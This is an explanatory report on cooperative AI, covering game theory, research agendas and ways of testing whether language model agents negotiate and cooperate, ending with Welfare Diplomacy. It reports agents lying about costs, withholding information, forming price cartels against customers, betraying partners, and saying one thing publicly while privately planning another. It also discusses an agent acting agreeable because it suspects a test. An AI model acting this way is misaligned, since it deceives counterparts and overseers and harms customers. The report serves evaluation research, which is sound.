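# Cooperative AI: testing with games whether AI agents negotiate and cooperate

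## What cooperative AI studies and the game theory it uses

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can find and keep to outcomes that benefit all the parties they deal with. Those parties may be people, companies or other AI systems, and they usually want somewhat different things. The field takes most of its vocabulary from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The field became practically relevant when companies began selling language model agents, which are language models with a goal, a memory and the ability to send messages or act over many steps. Such an agent can negotiate for its owner, and the other side may well use an agent too.

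In one such negotiation that failed, from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 bargained with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 over a single item. The item was worth 26.6 to the buyer and cost the seller 22.4, so any price in between would have left both better off. Each agent knew only its own figure, and they had six messages in total. The buyer opened at 23.3. The seller replied that its cost was higher than that and asked for 45. The buyer went up to 25, and the seller came down to 34, saying that 25 was below its cost. The buyer made a last offer of 26, the seller refused it for the same stated reason, and both got nothing. All three of the buyer's offers were above the seller's cost. At 26, the seller would have gained 3.6 and the buyer 0.6.

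The agents also wrote out reasoning that the other side could not see. In it, the seller calculated that a price of 25 would bring a profit of 2.6, and decided to push for more. The buyer believed the false claim and concluded that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25. Erdogan and colleagues do not call this deliberate deception or claim that the false statement caused the failure. They picked the conversation as an illustration, so it does not show how often such failures happen. In simulated supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that language model agents closed 98 to 99% of deals. But they took about three rounds to agree, and only about two thirds of the possible gains remained after the study accounted for the delay.

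In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human stepping in during the haggling. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model as their agent. Those people sold for less and paid more, yet they rated their deals as equally fair.

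### The 2020 agenda and its four areas

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, gave the field its name and outline. It defines cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It takes what each party wants as given, which separates the field from AI alignment, where the aim is to make a system pursue what its owner intends. The paper calls alignment a "vertical" problem, between an owner and a machine, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between several owners whose wishes all count. The failed sale was a horizontal problem because both agents could have served their owners faithfully and still missed the deal.

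The paper sorts the abilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and self-driving cars illustrate each one. Understanding means predicting what others will do, which often requires knowing what they want and believe. For example, a car has to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it. A car idling in a narrow parking lot needs communication to tell the drivers behind it that another car is about to pull out. Commitment means binding oneself to a promise. When car A wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, car B would make room if it could be sure that A would keep moving and not settle in B's lane. Institutions are the rules and structures around these interactions, such as a congestion charge, or a navigation app that steers a whole population of drivers onto routes that suit them better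 than the ones they would pick alone.

These areas overlap, but separating them helps identify why cooperation fails. Dafoe and colleagues cite work in political science which holds that rational parties fail to cooperate for only two reasons: they lack information, or they cannot make credible promises and threats. The sale had an information problem, since neither agent knew the other's figure or could prove its own. Cooperation also fails in the field's most famous game, even though that game has no information problem.

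### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Defecting means taking the selfish action; later in this report, it also means breaking an agreement for gain. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
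|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row gets more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for Column. Two players who reason this way therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

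Game theorists call that resting point a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The table has only one, mutual defection, where a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 by defecting. When only one player defects, the other gains 1 by defecting too.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because both players' payoffs rise from 1 to 3. Moving from exploitation (5 and 0) to mutual cooperation is not, because the exploiter loses 2. An outcome that allows no Pareto improvement is on the Pareto frontier. Outcomes on the frontier aren't necessarily good, since the exploitative outcome is one of them.

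These players could cooperate if they could make binding conditional commitments. If Row commits to cooperating if and only if Column does, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does better by cooperating. Repetition, reputation and contracts, which are discussed in detail later, are the usual ways to get a similar effect. Understanding the game better would not help the players, because they already know everything about it. Talking would not help either, because a player who promises to cooperate still earns more by breaking the promise.

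The Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to act selfishly but everyone does worse if they all do. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a formal test for two-player social dilemmas. Mutual cooperation must give each player a higher payoff than mutual defection (3 against 1), than being exploited (3 against 0), and than the average from a coin toss over who exploits whom (3 against 2.5). Players must also have at least one of two reasons to defect. These are greed, the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator (5 − 3 = 2), and fear, the loss avoided by not being exploited (1 − 0 = 1).

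Two other standard games each contain only one of those reasons. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. With Clifton's payoffs, two stag hunters get 3 each and two hare hunters get 1 each, while a lone hare hunter gets 2 and the abandoned partner 0. Nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, but a nervous player may still go for the hare. In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 10. A driver who keeps going defects out of greed and takes a big risk. An agent that defects in a Stag Hunt may just be cautious, while defecting in Chicken looks a lot more like aggression, so counting defections isn't enough to distinguish the two.

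All of these are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They fall between two extremes, zero-sum games and common-interest games. In a zero-sum game such as chess, Go or two-player poker, one player wins whatever the other loses, so the two have nothing to gain by cooperating. In a common-interest game, every outcome is equally good or bad for all players, as when two drivers must pick the same side of the road.

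Most of AI's best-known victories in games came in zero-sum games, for a mathematical reason. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed at least a certain payoff against any opponent. Equilibrium strategies don't carry this guarantee in other games. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but two drivers following different equilibria will collide when they meet. How well an agent plays such games therefore depends on its partner, which makes testing much harder.

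Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI research had focused too much on pure conflict. They compared citations and found that around 10 to 15% of machine learning papers' references on multi-agent topics were to work on games of pure conflict, against 2% in economics. Such games are a small share of those possible. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, and the great majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives some pair a chance to cooperate, if only against the third.

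The failed sale was a bargaining problem, a type of mixed-motive game in which several agreements beat no agreement but the parties prefer different ones. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, in this case zero for both. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) states the general condition for a single good. A mutually beneficial deal exists when the most the buyer would pay is no lower than the minimum the seller would accept. Any price from that minimum to that maximum leaves neither side worse off than walking away. In the failed sale, that meant any price from 22.4 to 26.6. The two gains add up to 4.2 at every price in this range, and raising the price by 1 moves 1 from the buyer to the seller, so no price in the range is a Pareto improvement on any other.

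Efficiency alone therefore doesn't determine the price. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. In the sale, his rule gives a price of 24.5, the midpoint, and each side gains 2.1. Other theorists have proposed other rules, and real bargainers need not follow any of them. Erdogan and colleagues distinguish value discovery, finding a trade that creates gains, from value capture, securing a larger share of those gains. The seller in their example had found a profitable trade by its second message, the fourth of the six, but lost the profit by trying to capture more.

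### Axelrod's tournaments

Testing cooperation by playing strategies against one another goes back to Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist. Around 1980 he invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. Fourteen programs entered. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, got the highest total score. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. It can never outscore the program it is playing, because it never defects first. It won by scoring well with many partners while other programs lowered each other's scores. Dafoe and colleagues,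 following Axelrod, attribute its success to being nice (it starts by cooperating), provocable (it answers defection), forgiving (it returns to cooperation when the other does) and clear (others can easily work out what it is doing). The result also depended on which programs entered. If every other entrant had always defected, and no program had played its own copy, tit for tat would have come last, because it would have cooperated in the first round of every match while its opponent defected.

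### Where the research agendas differ

Jesse Clifton published his agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, in January 2020, some months before the draft by Dafoe and colleagues. It concentrates on the worst cases: destructive conflict, extortion and carried-out threats involving AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton borrows heavily from the study of war. In that literature, rational states might fight because they cannot trust each other to honour a settlement, because they hold private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or because they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

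Clifton uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell to argue that the last reason is weak. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting a war lowers each side's payoff by 10. War then yields 50 for the first country and 30 for the second on average. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the territory, which yields 60 and 40 on average, a Pareto improvement. But the loser of the simulated war then has to hand over the territory, so the problem of trust remains. Clifton therefore emphasizes credible commitments and private information.

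Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, focus more on the theory itself, which they think needs new foundations for players that are software. They first warn that alignment won't solve everything, using an example of two agents that want almost exactly what their makers want. The agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent cares about that overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen the lower level, or 2 each if they tie. At 7 and 7, both get 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues all the way down. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, which makes the service worthless.

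Software also has options that people lack. An agent may face a copy of itself, for instance when two owners use the same model. It could then reason that its copy will make the same choice, so both will get 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and cooperate for that reason. This reasoning is invalid in standard game theory, since one agent's choice does not cause the other's, but philosophers have argued over the point for decades. Agents might also read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, the chain of nested simulations eventually reaches the 1% case and stops, and both cooperate. With the payoffs used here, a program that always defects would average only 1.04 against it, well short of the 3 from mutual cooperation. So far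 this is mostly theory, and Conitzer and Oesterheld leave open how an agent that learns would come to behave this way.

The broadest agenda comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field. The foundation began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, according to its *Chief Executive Officer* recruitment notice. In June 2026, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced a further fund for research on large numbers of interacting agents with different owners. One of the fund's four priorities is realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces.

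*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which the foundation published, catalogues what can go wrong and sorts the failures by the agents' goals and how others want them to behave. One of these failures, miscoordination, happens when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate. In one experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

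In this scheme, conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. In collusion, the agents do cooperate, but outsiders would prefer that they didn't. For example, after German petrol stations adopted price-setting algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The earlier agendas mention this danger mostly in passing, though Dafoe and colleagues warn that groups can use cooperative skill to exclude or coerce others.

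Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating, but they suggest that conflict and collusion could get worse with greater capability because these problems stem from the agents' goals. Erdogan and colleagues found a result consistent with this concern in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price. When the agents learned everyone's exact values instead of only their ranking, sellers asked for more and many trades fell through. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 then realised 64.1% of the possible gains, down from 94.6%, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 93.6% to 92.0%. Comparing two models provides only weak evidence, and the effect of the extra information varied a lot between models, but the result gives some reason to doubt that more capable agents will cooperate better by default. Because what an agent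 can do may differ from what it tends to do, researchers have to specify which of the two a test measures.

Cooperative AI also needs a definition of failure. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is off the Pareto frontier. Under this definition, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a conflict, but an outcome where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 is not.

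## Deciding what counts as cooperation

A tester who only checks whether the players reached the Pareto frontier would pass an exploitative agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses a stricter standard in its announcement of the *Concordia Contest 2024*, a competition for language model agents. It defines cooperative intelligence as how well an agent can pursue its own goals while also raising social welfare, in many kinds of environment and with many kinds of partner. Social welfare means how well everyone affected does, taken together. If it is the sum of the payoffs, exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma falls short, because the total is 5 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. An agent that gives everything away also falls short, since it doesn't achieve its own goals, and so does one that cooperates only with copies of itself.

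This definition covers only what an agent can do, so a tester still has to decide whether to measure outcomes (whether the group did well), capabilities (whether the agent can find and secure joint gains) or propensities (whether it tends to do so).

### Outcomes, capabilities and propensities

Outcomes are the easiest to measure, but the same bad outcome can have opposite causes. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Agents could send information without penalty, and the instructions told all of them to maximize the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for what it needed, answering every request and submitting finished work immediately. Two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash,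 reached only 17% and 31% of that total.

The researchers then let a program take over one side of the exchange. When the program answered all requests, so that the agents only had to ask and submit, o3 rose to 95% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed low at 26%. When it sent all the requests, so that the agents mainly had to answer, o3 stayed at 15% and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 86%. So o3 could do the work but didn't share, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared but was bad at asking and submitting. In its private reasoning, o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by only 10%.

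The method isn't perfect. Agents running on o3-mini, a smaller model, reached 50% in the ordinary game but only 17% when the program did the asking. Yadav and colleagues count this as a failure to cooperate. But in the ordinary game, the agents' truthful replies came to 95% of the requests they received. Unwillingness to share would have held them back there too, so the automatic requests probably changed how they behaved.

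How an agent tends to behave also depends on how people ask. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, gave models ten invented local disputes, about matters such as a bike lane or the site of a shelter, and scored from 1 to 5 how well each answer preserved the other side's concerns. When asked for a fair compromise, the Claude models scored 5. When a user on one side asked for the sharpest framing and brief caveats, Claude Haiku dropped to 2.8 and Claude Sonnet to 2.7. Haiku refused or redirected every request to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed, so a test with only that blatant request would have given it a perfect score. The exact numbers are rough because the study used ten scenarios and a Claude model as the main judge, but the average fell for all seven models under the subtler request for sharp framing and brief caveats.

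Capability scores are a poor substitute for measuring these tendencies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies have become alike in competitive skill but still differ in how much they cooperate. The study ran the newest models only once in each condition, so its figures for individual models are imprecise.

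Propensities also need a different kind of scale, because an agent can have too much of one. The usual model of a capability test gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves:

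P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lowest and highest levels that suit the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The chance of success is about one half at either limit and falls towards zero outside that range.

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, use this approach to build a scale of cooperativeness from −3 to +3. An agent at −3 would refuse to link its power grid with a neighbour's even if refusing destroyed its own sector. An agent at 0 cooperates when joint work serves its assigned goal and declines when it doesn't. An agent above 0 might process 90 of 100 files to spare its partner, risking a crash, even though the best split is 50 each. Romero, Li and colleagues treat cooperativeness as separate from altruism and competitiveness, since a good team player may be both cooperative and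 competitive. Language models wrote and rated the test questions, and the paper doesn't yet measure how cooperative any AI system is.

### One poor deal, four explanations

Consider again the item that cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer. Suppose a different seller agent accepts the buyer's first offer of 22.6. The seller gains 0.2 and the buyer gains 4. The deal is on the Pareto frontier and realises all the possible gains, so it would get full marks on a test of outcomes. But the seller's owner would be less satisfied, because the agent earned 1.9 less than it would have at the midpoint price.

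The agent may have wanted the buyer to do well. It may be a weak bargainer that didn't see a counteroffer would have worked. It may have misread a rule, for example by assuming that a failed sale carries a penalty. Or it may have recognised the test and guessed that the researchers wanted to see an agreeable agent. The transcript of offers would be the same in all four cases.

Three further trials would separate these explanations. In the first, the seller sets the price alone, knowing that the buyer must accept anything up to 26.6, so bargaining skill no longer matters. In the second, the researchers ask the agent beforehand what it would earn at various prices and with no deal, correct any mistakes, and then repeat the original sale. In the third, they place the sale inside an ordinary-looking work assignment that gives the agent no reason to suspect a test. If only one cause is at work,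 the seller should get these prices:

| Cause of the poor deal | Seller sets the price alone | Researchers check the rules first | Agent does not suspect a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Low | Low | Low |
| Weak bargaining | High | Low | Low |
| Misread rule | High | High | Low |
| Wish to look good | Low | Low | High |

A real agent's behavior may have several of these causes at once, and its choices vary from run to run, so researchers need to repeat each trial many times. The third trial is the hardest to arrange because researchers can't be sure what a model suspects.

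A generous agent isn't necessarily what a tester should hope for. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation separates cooperativeness from pure altruism, arguing that few people would deploy an agent that others can easily exploit. It wants to fund work on propensities that lead to mutual benefit even when some of the other agents are exploiters.

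### Testing properties one at a time

Cecilia Elena Tilli, an associate director at the foundation, would base testing on this kind of separation. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, first posted in November 2025, she proposes testing separate properties of agents, partly because she doubts that results from simulated dilemmas carry over to real settings. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has a property and, separately, how that property affects what happens when agents interact. They could then test one property with many different tasks, which makes it easier to see whether an odd result comes from the wording of a single game.

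Tilli sorts the properties into five clusters. The table gives one property from each cluster and one way it could have led to the seller's poor deal.

| Cluster | Example of a property | Possible role in the poor deal |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Altruism: accepting a cost to benefit others | The seller wanted the buyer to gain |
| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind: predicting what others want and will do | It misjudged how much the buyer would pay |
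| Communication and commitments | Credibility: making others believe a true statement or a threat | It could not make a refusal convincing |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Normative compliance: following the norms it identifies | It treated haggling as rude |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Exploitability: how easily others can take advantage of it | It had no defence against low offers |

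She doesn't claim that the properties are good or bad in themselves. A tendency to punish, for instance, helped tit for tat sustain cooperation, but it could also prolong a feud. She also doesn't expect today's propensities to predict those of future agents, because today's propensities come mainly from training models to be helpful and harmless.

Tilli admits that a lot depends on how researchers specify the properties. If the list omits something important or describes it badly, earlier results might become obsolete. She would therefore keep whole games as a check. Researchers would use the agents' properties to predict how a game will go, then run the game to test the prediction. Her 2026 workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents.

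Pricing experiments show why that check is necessary. Tilli's list includes how much an agent discounts future rewards. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested patient sellers, which were told to care a lot about future profits. Two patient sellers settled on prices about 22% above the single-round Nash equilibrium. The figure was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, so knowing that every seller was patient would not have been enough to predict the prices.

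### When cooperation harms outsiders

Those sellers were cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. A clearer example comes from a simulated vending-machine market run by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business simulations. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors all paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

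Suppose there are only two sellers, and that without such an agreement, competition would have brought the price down to $1.60. At that price, 100 customers buy and the sellers make $10 between them. At $2.15, suppose 80 customers still buy and the sellers make $52. The agreement leaves the sellers $42 better off, but those 80 customers pay $44 more in total, and the other 20 go without a drink they would have bought at $1.60.

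For the sellers alone, this is a social dilemma in which keeping the price high counts as mutual cooperation. A price cartel also meets one published definition of the field's aim. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, a commentary in *Nature* by Kate Larson and colleagues calls for AI that can promote "mutually beneficial joint action", which a cartel is for its members. An agent at 0 on the scale by Romero and colleagues, which cooperates when doing so serves its assigned goal, would also join the cartel if its goal were profit. The foundation's definition excludes the cartel only if the tester counts the customers' losses as part of social welfare.

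Counting broken promises doesn't solve the problem. Sol betrayed its partners, and its customers saved a cent. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in the same market, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-coordination schemes and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. That record makes Claude an unreliable partner, but it doesn't show whether customers would have been better off if Claude had kept the truces.

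To detect collusion, a tester has to record both what the agents intended and what happened to prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) define collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. They look for coordination together with prices above the competitive level. Their market had five sellers who valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers who valued it at $100, with a competitive price of $90. They recorded messages, private reasoning, asking prices, trade prices and profits, and ran the market both with and without messaging between sellers.

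When the sellers could send messages, their reasoning showed more coordination, and they asked for more than $90 on average. But the average trade price was $90.52, close enough to the competitive price that the difference could be due to chance, and total profit was lower than without messages ($451 against $613). Someone who read only the reasoning might have reported a working cartel, even though trade prices showed hardly any sign of one.

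Messages alone can also be misleading. NeuronFeed reports that in another Andon Labs test, Claude Fable 5 wrote to a competitor, "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match competitors' prices.

High prices may also come from poor strategy, as the seller's low price might have. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), agents running on GPT-4, now an old model, kept prices 12 to 32% above the Nash level while making nearly optimal investments. The paper takes this as evidence of intentional collusion, since the agents were evidently good at optimising. But investing 20% was the best choice in 99.8% of decisions, which makes investment a much easier problem than deciding how much to produce when competitors are deciding too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* has a more convincing control. Its sellers priced competitively when told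 to care little about future profits, which agents unable to find the competitive price would not have done.

The tester also needs to record the exact instructions given to the agents, because the wording can affect how they behave. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers charged significantly more under one prompt than under another, though neither prompt told them to collude. Adding a warning lowered prices but left them above the Nash level.

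A score based only on the agent's own profit ignores all of this. Andon Labs ranks agents in its vending simulation by the money they end up with. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and also scored worse, but doesn't show that one caused the other. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in separate business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. A tester who wants the ranking to reflect cooperation in the foundation's sense would have to subtract what the customers lost.

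## Choosing a game that rewards cooperation

Penalizing an agent for its customers' losses is fair only if the rules of the game allow it to do well without causing them. In many popular test games, the players either have no reason to betray each other or cannot all gain. The table compares the main families of games.

| Family | Example | What a good score shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
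| Common-interest games | Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score | The agents can read each other's hints and divide the work | Whether they would cooperate if their interests differed |
| Two-by-two dilemmas | Prisoner's Dilemma | The agent picks the cooperative action at these payoffs | Whether it can work out a deal or plan over many steps |
| Shared-resource games | Fishing from a common lake | The group held back enough to keep the stock alive | Whether the agents cared about each other or followed a hint in the prompt |
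| Bargaining exercises | Sale of a single item | The agents found a deal that beats no deal | Whether they would keep to the deal afterwards |
| Alliance games | Diplomacy | The agent can find allies and plan with them | Whether it would cooperate with everyone, since somebody has to lose |
| Hidden-role games | Werewolf, Among Us | The agent can deceive others or see through deception | Whether it would deceive where the rules don't call for it |

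Common-interest games are the easiest to score because the players share one result. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, includes Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. An agent in these games must infer its teammates' intentions from partial information and do a useful share of the work, but it never has a reason to cheat them. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues point out in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) that such games leave out negotiation and commitment, which agents need once their interests differ. Melting Pot, a suite of simulated environments, includes mixed-motive games but leaves little room for communication or long-term planning.

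Two-by-two dilemmas take little compute to run, and researchers can calculate the best joint outcome exactly. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and similar games to test 15 leading models, pairing each model with itself. Pairing different models lowered the scores by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

Defection in a one-round dilemma is also hard to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in such games, whether or not they reason at length before answering. Defecting is the equilibrium choice in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so the models may be uncooperative, or they may simply have analyzed the payoffs correctly.

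In shared-resource games, agents that keep a lake full of fish may just be doing calculations that the researchers put in the prompt. GovSim is a simulation in which language model agents draw on a common resource that they can exhaust. A *Reproducibility Study* of it examined a prompt that gave agents both a moral principle and numerical instructions, and found that the improvement came mainly from the numerical instructions.

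Bargaining benchmarks have a similar weakness, since some deals are easy to guess. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* therefore adds a baseline in which the agents cannot communicate, to check whether success requires negotiation. Pollo et al., in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, repeated a bargaining benchmark's experiments on additional models and found that the benchmark gave no clear basis for comparing models.

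Hidden-role games measure deception more directly. In the version of Among Us that *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes, most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and a few are secretly impostors. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once they are as numerous as the remaining crew. Because an impostor that answered every question honestly would soon be ejected, lying in this game shows that an agent can deceive but is little evidence that it tends to do so elsewhere.

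Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that most realistic settings with several agents mix cooperation and competition. A tester who wants that mixture, along with free conversation and long-term planning, might choose an alliance game. Researchers keep building new ones, such as the conquest game in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), but Diplomacy has the longest history in AI research.

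### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game from the 1950s, set in early 20th-century Europe. Seven players each control one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and each centre can support one army or fleet. Every power starts with three centres except Russia, which starts with four. The first player to hold a majority, 18 centres, wins.

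Each game year has two rounds of movement, in spring and autumn. In winter, players who have gained centres may build units, and players who have lost centres must remove some. Before each round of movement, players can talk in private and promise anything, but no rule makes them keep their word. Everyone then writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time, so a player discovers a broken promise only when the other side's units move.

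All units are equally strong, so the players need each other. Suppose a German army in Munich attacks a French army in Burgundy. With one unit on each side, the attack fails. If a second army supports the attack, the Germans have two against one and push the French army out. That second army could be German, or just as well an English army in Belgium. A player with three or four units rarely gets far without such help.

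*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that the game is nevertheless zero-sum. A player who reaches 18 centres takes everything, and players who agree to a draw share a fixed pot. The online platform webDiplomacy can divide that pot either equally among the surviving players or in proportion to the square of each survivor's number of centres. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, the first rule gives them a third each, while the second gives them about 66%, 23% and 11%. Under either rule, a player can get more only if another player gets less.

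This makes the obvious measures of cooperation useless for the group as a whole. The payoffs always add up to the same total and every possible result is on the Pareto frontier, so a vicious game and a friendly one would get the same score. Two allies help each other, but at the expense of the other five players. Since only one player can win outright, each ally also has to consider when to turn on the other.

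### Redesigning the game

Mukobi and colleagues, who came from several universities, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, kept the map and the fighting but changed what the players are trying to achieve. They wanted the game to meet three requirements:

- All the players can do better by working together, and it is rational for each of them to do so. More precisely, at least one Nash equilibrium should be a Pareto improvement on another, and reaching the best outcomes should take real cooperative skill.
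- Skilled play relies more on cooperating with everyone than on betraying others or ganging up on them.
- The players face bargaining problems, so they have to settle on one of several good agreements and risk ending up with a worse outcome if they can't.

Simple games tend not to meet all three requirements. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the players have no better one to reach. The Stag Hunt has two, but hunting the stag together is better for both players, so they have nothing to bargain over. Standard Diplomacy involves plenty of bargaining between allies, but it fails all three requirements once the tester counts all seven players.

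The new version, Welfare Diplomacy, changes three rules. After each winter, every player receives welfare points equal to the number of supply centres it controls minus the number of units it has. The game ends after a fixed number of years, even if a player holds 18 centres. Each player tries to maximise its own points, so there is no winner.

A player with five centres and two units therefore earns three points that year. If it disbands both units, it will earn five points a year as long as it keeps its centres, but it will be unable to defend them. Keeping one unit throughout a ten-year game lowers a player's score by ten points. If the players own all 34 centres and have no units, they earn 34 points a year between them, and every unit that anyone keeps lowers the total by one. War is now wasteful for the group, although it may still benefit the attacker.

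Mukobi and colleagues also considered a simpler change, a fixed-length game in which each player's score is something like the square root of its final number of centres. Going from one centre to two would add 0.41 to a player's score, while going from nine to ten would add only 0.16, so large powers would have less reason to fight for more. But the researchers suspected that players would take the neutral centres and then leave their armies standing still. That requires much less cooperation than getting rid of an army while the neighbours still have theirs.

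### Why early disarmament needs a threat

Mukobi and colleagues analysed a toy version of the game, with at least six players, to show that rational players could disarm. Each player starts with one unit in its home centre, which borders only a neutral centre of its own. The neutral centres all border one another. In the first year, every player moves its unit into its neutral centre. It then has two centres and one unit, so it can earn one point a year, or two points a year once it disbands the unit.

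Suppose that all players disband in the winter of year k, in a game that lasts T years. Each of them earns one point in each of the k − 1 years before that winter, and two points in each of the remaining T − k + 1 years:

total = (k − 1) + 2(T − k + 1) = 2T − k + 1

In a ten-year game, each player gets 20 points if everyone disarms in the first year, 16 if they wait until the fifth and 11 if they wait until the tenth. Every player loses a point for each year of delay, so disarming earlier is a Pareto improvement.

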